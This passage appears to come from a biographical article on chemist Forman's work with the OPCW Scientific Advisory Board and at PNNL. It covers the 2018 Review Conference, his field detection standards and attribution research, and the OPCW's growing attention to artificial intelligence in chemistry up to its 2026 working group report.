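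The recommendations of a working group of States Parties are somewhat better evidence that the board's advice as a whole had influence. In July 2018 the group recommended that the OPCW consider risk-based verification and new technologies for inspectors, as the board had also recommended. The group had begun drafting before the board published its report, but it had already heard the board's findings. Some governments were evidently listening, though they might have reached the same ideas without the board. Forman and Timperley accepted that science was only one of many considerations in a policy decision and that advice was not always taken up.

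### The Fourth Review Conference

The board's report went to the Fourth Review Conference, which met in The Hague from 21 to 30 November 2018. Forman had already presented the recommendations, with slides, to the group of States Parties that discusses industry inspections (Forman, 2018, *Scientific Advisory Board Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference*). Timperley, the board's chair, presented them at the conference. The slides for that talk list Tang as vice-chair (Timperley and Tang, 2018, *Scientific Advisory Board Briefing to the Fourth Review Conference*).

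In a statement to the conference, Iran (2018) thanked the board but argued that the OPCW and its Secretariat should not apply the board's conclusions until States Parties had discussed them. It added that scientists disagreed about some of the issues, even within the board. Iran was right that the Convention leaves policy to governments. But if every technical suggestion had to wait for States Parties, the Secretariat would lose much of its freedom to improve its own training and laboratory methods.

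The conference failed to agree on a final document, so its chair, Ambassador Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, issued a report on his own authority. The first version of the OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) identified 18 passages on which delegations could not agree, many of them about Syria or other recent uses of chemical weapons. The 18 did not include the paragraph on the board, which "noted" the board's report and included a request that the Director-General and the Executive Council take its recommendations into account.

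The OPCW's revised version kept that paragraph but replaced the list with a statement that delegations had worked on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The board's work therefore does not seem to have caused the failure, but the conference did not formally adopt the request to use it. An independent daily report for the CWC Coalition (2018), a civil society network, predicted that the lack of a substantive report would have political consequences but would not affect the OPCW's daily operations.

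One of the disputed passages concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as powerful anaesthetics. The board thought it had exhausted the technical discussion of these chemicals and saw no value in reopening it, because the facts had not changed. The remaining dispute was largely about whether police could lawfully use them as weapons, which further work on the chemistry could not resolve.

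Crowley and his colleagues had asked the conference to set up a working group on that legal question. They also wanted it to strengthen the Secretariat's ability to forecast scientific developments and its authority to bring specific concerns to States Parties. They saw Forman's post and the board's briefings as advances to build on, but thought the OPCW could not follow so many converging sciences alone, so they urged scientists outside it to track relevant technologies too. Their article drew heavily on the board's report, so it is not an independent check on the board's science, but it does show that informed outsiders thought the OPCW should do more. The chair's report was more cautious. It encouraged governments and the Secretariat to keep convergence under review, and encouraged governments to consider voluntary contributions to the board's trust fund.

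The board had also recommended that States Parties consider reviewing the Schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, and States Parties adopted it on 27 November 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). Üzümcü had connected the board's recommendation with Britain's request for OPCW help after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018. The board made its general call for a review about eight weeks after the attack, and the attack is the more likely cause of the proposal.

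## Work at PNNL and statements on artificial intelligence

Forman joined Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in 2020 and has mostly worked there on detecting dangerous substances, tracing their source and advising on the treaties that ban them. He was still a science and technology adviser there in August 2025, according to Taylor's *PNNL Experts Share Their Insights* (2025). An undated PNNL staff page lists him in the Global Science, Technology, and Policy group.

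### Detectors for use outside the laboratory

In 2021 the standards organization ASTM International published two standards that Forman co-wrote on detecting fentanyl in the field. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a very small amount can kill. E3289 is a guide to using the detection equipment, for people such as police officers who find an unknown powder. E3290 is a test method for establishing how well the equipment performs. Agencies need it to compare detectors because manufacturers may have tested their products on different samples and under different conditions.

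The same year, he and seven colleagues surveyed the market in handheld Raman spectrometers for the US Department of Homeland Security. These instruments shine a laser on a sample and record changes in the scattered light, which form a pattern characteristic of the chemical. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper on what users want from genetic tests and DNA sequencing in the field. The subject was related to the assays he had developed in industry and to a concern of the 2017 Rio workshop, whether laboratory methods work in the field.

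Forman has also returned to another idea from Rio, looking for signs of an attack in plants. He has been on the committee that evaluates entries to the OPCW's Plant Biomarker Challenge since 2020. He also co-wrote two chapters for the 2023 edition of the "Blue Book", a Finnish manual of procedures for identifying chemical warfare agents. One reviews the chemicals relevant to the Convention, and the other covers a subject new to the manual, using vegetation to detect exposure to chemical agents. Forman gave a talk called "Expanding Scheduled Chemical Universe" at the event in Helsinki where the manual was released, according to PNNL (2024). PNNL is not among the roughly 30 laboratories that the OPCW designates to analyse its samples.

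### Treaty advice and the tracing of attacks

In August 2023 Forman went to Geneva as an adviser to the US delegation at a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has been in force since 1975 and has more than 180 members, but it has no equivalent of the OPCW. The options the group was considering included mechanisms for reviewing new science. According to PNNL's *Forman Serves on U.S. Delegation to Biological Weapons Convention* (2023), his task was to advise the US representatives on science and technology, and on how treaty organisations obtain scientific advice.

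He therefore brought his OPCW experience to a treaty whose members were still debating whether to set up a comparable process. At the OPCW he could not take instructions from any government, but in Geneva he was supporting one. In the PNNL notice he spoke in general terms, calling science advice critical to informing decision-makers about the issues before them. The notice gives no indication of what he advised or whether the delegation followed it.

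His other main subject has been attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. In June 2018, States Parties gave the OPCW this task for chemical attacks in Syria. Ordinary analysis can show that a sample contains sarin, but attribution needs further evidence, such as impurities that link the sample to a production method or a particular stock, together with information from outside the laboratory about who had access to it.

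In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out studies for Congress, consulted nearly two dozen experts on these methods, including Forman and two PNNL colleagues. It published its report in September 2023. As PNNL's *New Report Highlights Key Technologies that Can Identify Source of Chemical Weapons* (2023) summarises the findings, most of the useful technologies were already established and commercially available. Many newer techniques for reading chemical signatures still needed development and validation before decision-makers could rely on them. The office named four common obstacles:

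- samples that are too small, too dilute or too degraded
- too little reference material to compare them with
- security rules that prevent people from sharing information
- poor coordination between researchers and the agencies that give them tasks

These are the office's findings, and Forman was one of many contributors. He himself said the office's recommendations would make it harder for attackers to escape accountability. Better instruments would not remove two of the obstacles, secrecy and poor coordination, because these are not chemical problems.

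Forman also wrote for readers outside chemistry with Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW colleague. Their 2021 article on banning chemical weapons in the Asia-Pacific is subtitled "Scientific Progress vs. Political Will". *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* (Forman and Kelle, 2022), a longer work, begins with the long history of chemical weapons, which states and other groups have developed and used.

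### The 2015 briefing on autonomous systems

Forman began speaking publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) while he was still at the OPCW. On 30 November 2015 he briefed diplomats on autonomous systems and AI in chemistry. His slides, *Developments in Science and Technology*, introduced the subject with connected devices, robots and the self-driving car, his example of a machine that makes decisions. He then discussed uses closer to chemistry: clinical trials, the engineering of microbes to make chemicals, and medical diagnosis, with IBM's Watson as the example.

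Under the heading "Opportunities for the CWC", he set out the four main parts of the Convention's work: disarmament, non-proliferation, protection against chemical weapons, and international cooperation. He connected the new technology to them mainly through data collection, and also pointed to the difficulties of collecting data. He included a slide titled "The Future or Now?" on how expectations of a new technology tend to rise and collapse, and answered on his last slide that "The Future is Now".

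No slide heading dealt with misuse. Forman illustrated how widely technology spreads with the example of one chemical company that had facilities in 80 States Parties. Such slides could equally support a warning or a hopeful forecast, but he listed "Opportunities (customized solutions)" among the points for the future and did not list risks. This doesn't show that he saw none, because slides omit most of what a speaker says.

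The same closing slide contained the question "Decision making – human or automated?" but no answer to it. The question matters for a treaty because a wrong accusation can damage relations between governments. If software detects a mismatch between two countries' trade declarations, somebody still has to decide whether the cause is a typing error or a hidden shipment.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board later took up the subject. Participants discussed AI at the 2017 Rio workshop, and the board's 2018 report to the Review Conference had a section on big data, informatics and AI. The board recommended that it and the Secretariat keep assessing these fields. Forman was the board's secretary at the time, but the advice was the consensus of its members.

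### The 2022 workshop and chapter

The board acted on that recommendation in June 2022, more than two years after Forman had left, by holding a two-day workshop at OPCW headquarters with IUPAC, the international chemistry union. Forman was one of five IUPAC representatives who helped to organise the workshop, on behalf of the union's committee on green chemistry, and one of its three moderators. Topics included automated synthesis, chemical safety and security, and the ethics of AI.

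The speakers described several kinds of tool. Software for retrosynthesis starts with the molecule a chemist wants and works backwards to simpler starting materials. Generative models propose new molecules, estimate their properties, and use those estimates to improve the next proposals. Richard Bourne of the University of Leeds described reactors that search for a reaction's best conditions with little human labour. In one example, his laboratory ran 46 experiments in 37 hours, using only 200 milligrams of sample in each.

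Bourne said someone might use such automation for chemical weapons research, but suggested it could also help people destroy toxic chemicals from a safer distance. Sean Ekins, whose company uses AI to look for medicines, described his team's demonstration that this kind of software can also propose toxic molecules. He asked for more attention to security and ethics.

Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that people should take the danger seriously but not exaggerate it. He pointed out that predicted properties are unconfirmed and that a model may be unreliable for molecules unlike those in its training data. A proposed synthesis route also left many practical questions unanswered, such as which solvent to use and in what order to add the ingredients. His argument was good in 2022, but it depended on the limits of the software at the time. Another speaker, Marwin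 Segler of Microsoft, described similar limits and expected more data and automation to reduce them.

Segler also gave the most definite forecast. Within five to ten years (2027 to 2032), he expected AI to plan syntheses, optimise reactions and generate new molecules. He also expected better simulations of atoms, more success in finding biological targets for drugs, and algorithms that could extrapolate further beyond their data. By March 2026, earlier than he had forecast, a working group of the board had found that AI was already speeding up the search for workable synthetic routes and helping to optimise reaction conditions.

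Forman and seven co-authors published an account of the workshop the next year. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*, Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues (2023) concluded that AI was already important in chemistry and would become more so, and that chemists should focus on developing its positive uses. They called training scientists to recognise possible misuse "critical". They were more tentative about restricting the tools, writing that more security around the software "may be appropriate".

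They wanted chemists to talk to AI ethics institutes about guidance for preventing misuse, and proposed the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for responsible chemistry, as a starting point. The proposal fits Forman's earlier interests, since he had co-written an article about the guidelines in 2018. But he shares the conclusions with seven other people, and nothing shows which ones he contributed. The forecasts and warnings from Segler, Coley and the other speakers are their own views.

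Also in 2022, Forman and Kelle contributed the chapter "Verifying the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in a Digitalized World" to *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig. Like the 2015 briefing, the chapter concerns checking compliance with the Convention. Other chapters cover AI in relation to biological and nuclear weapons.

### Forensic standards and the 2025 remarks

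In October 2024 Forman moderated a session on peaceful uses of chemistry at the OPCW's first global conference on AI, in Rabat, Morocco. The session's speakers came from farming, drug manufacture, the chemical industry and research. According to the conference programme, the OPCW's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), other moderators led the sessions on terrorism and on challenges to the Convention. The organisers may have asked Forman to take his session, so its subject does not necessarily reflect his views.

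Forman made his clearest personal statement on new technology in June 2025, at a forum in Washington on reducing the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Johns Hopkins University organised the forum with support from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Speaking on a panel about attributing chemical and biological attacks, Forman said that emerging technologies could support attribution "in powerful ways", but that they "cannot simply replace traditional forensic approaches and standards" in decisions about whether to hold someone accountable for an attack.

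He was speaking of emerging technologies in general. On AI specifically, the panel discussed how AI tools, if people could trust them, might help to identify perpetrators by searching and connecting many streams of information. Taylor reports this as a theme of the discussion and does not attribute it to Forman or to either of the other two panellists. The panel also discussed how false narratives can damage an investigation's credibility, and the need to combine technical with non-technical evidence.

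The Government Accountability Office's findings support Forman's caution. A program that compares samples needs reliable examples to learn from, and chemical forensics lacks reference data, among other things. A fluent or confident-sounding result would not make up for the missing data. Investigators would also need to know how often the method gives a wrong match, because the accused state will ask.

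This is an argument for testing AI tools before relying on them, and it still allows many uses. An investigator could use a program to pick out ten suspicious shipments from a million records, then check those ten by established methods. A mistake at that stage would waste time, but it would be much more serious if the program's output were itself the evidence against a government. Forman's own laboratory is trying to develop such tools. Fanny Chu, a PNNL data scientist who also moderated a session in Rabat, leads work on algorithms that compare samples when forensic data are sparse.

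### The OPCW's work on AI since 2024

The OPCW has given AI much more attention than it did in Forman's time. In April 2024 its Director-General, Fernando Arias, brought ten outside experts to The Hague to discuss AI, and in July he announced a temporary working group on it. The Rabat conference followed in October, with 190 participants from 46 States Parties. The organisation also started an AI research challenge and chose four projects on identifying chemicals and forensics.

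The OPCW and China organised a smaller, more practical workshop in Shanghai in June 2025 for 39 participants from 28 States Parties. One of the case studies was China's AI regulations. Participants were concerned about misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, and also about data privacy, chemical workers' jobs and the widening gap between countries with and without the technology. According to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025), this was the organisation's first AI training programme for States Parties, and it planned to hold one every year.

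In April 2026 the OPCW devoted its annual Seoul workshop on peaceful chemistry to AI for the first time, as Indian Chemical News reported in *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). The OPCW (2026) invited government officials with a strong background in chemistry or chemical engineering. In September China hosted another international workshop, in Hangzhou, where Chinese vice minister Xie Yuansheng offered to help develop AI "public goods" for the ban on chemical weapons and to help developing countries acquire digital skills, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

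The working group on AI produced the most detailed advice. It had 15 members from 14 States Parties and worked throughout 2025. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member from the consulting firm Accenture, chaired it. Forman was neither a member nor an invited speaker, but three of the five speakers from his Rabat session took part: Michael Kuiper and Anya Gryn'ova as members, and Luke Rogers as a speaker. This overlap is a sign of how small the field is, but it isn't evidence that Forman influenced the group.

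Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains 16 recommendations. The most concrete is for a system to help process the declarations that governments submit. Software would turn old and new declarations into machine-readable text, translate them and extract the relevant data into a secure, searchable database. Experts could correct and approve every record, and the system would log each change. The group also suggested using AI to look for inconsistencies in declarations, analyse satellite images before a mission and create training exercises for inspectors.

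Much of this resembles the opportunities in Forman's 2015 slides, where data collection was the main link between AI and the Convention. The group went further on his question about human or automated decisions. It wanted people to keep both judgement and responsibility, with AI adding to existing verification methods. For chemical detection, it called for task-specific models and independent checks of claims about their performance. This is close to what Forman told the Washington forum about forensic standards, though he was discussing how to identify culprits and the group was mainly concerned with identifying chemicals.

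The group gave misuse far more space than Forman had in 2015. It found that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It was also concerned about remotely operated automated laboratories, because inspectors may no longer see the usual signs of weapons work. These laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but commercial versions were spreading. The group recommended that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs for national authorities and contact companies that sell synthesis-planning software, especially those that do not check who their users are.

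The 2022 workshop concentrated on training and ethics for scientists and made only a tentative suggestion about the security of the software. By 2026 the advice also extended to software companies and national authorities, but the group did not propose that the OPCW regulate AI.

The group also used AI to write its report. Over several months, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, combined members' contributions into draft text, while the members checked the work and made the final decisions. They thought the result was better than either people or software could have produced alone, but they described no test of this.
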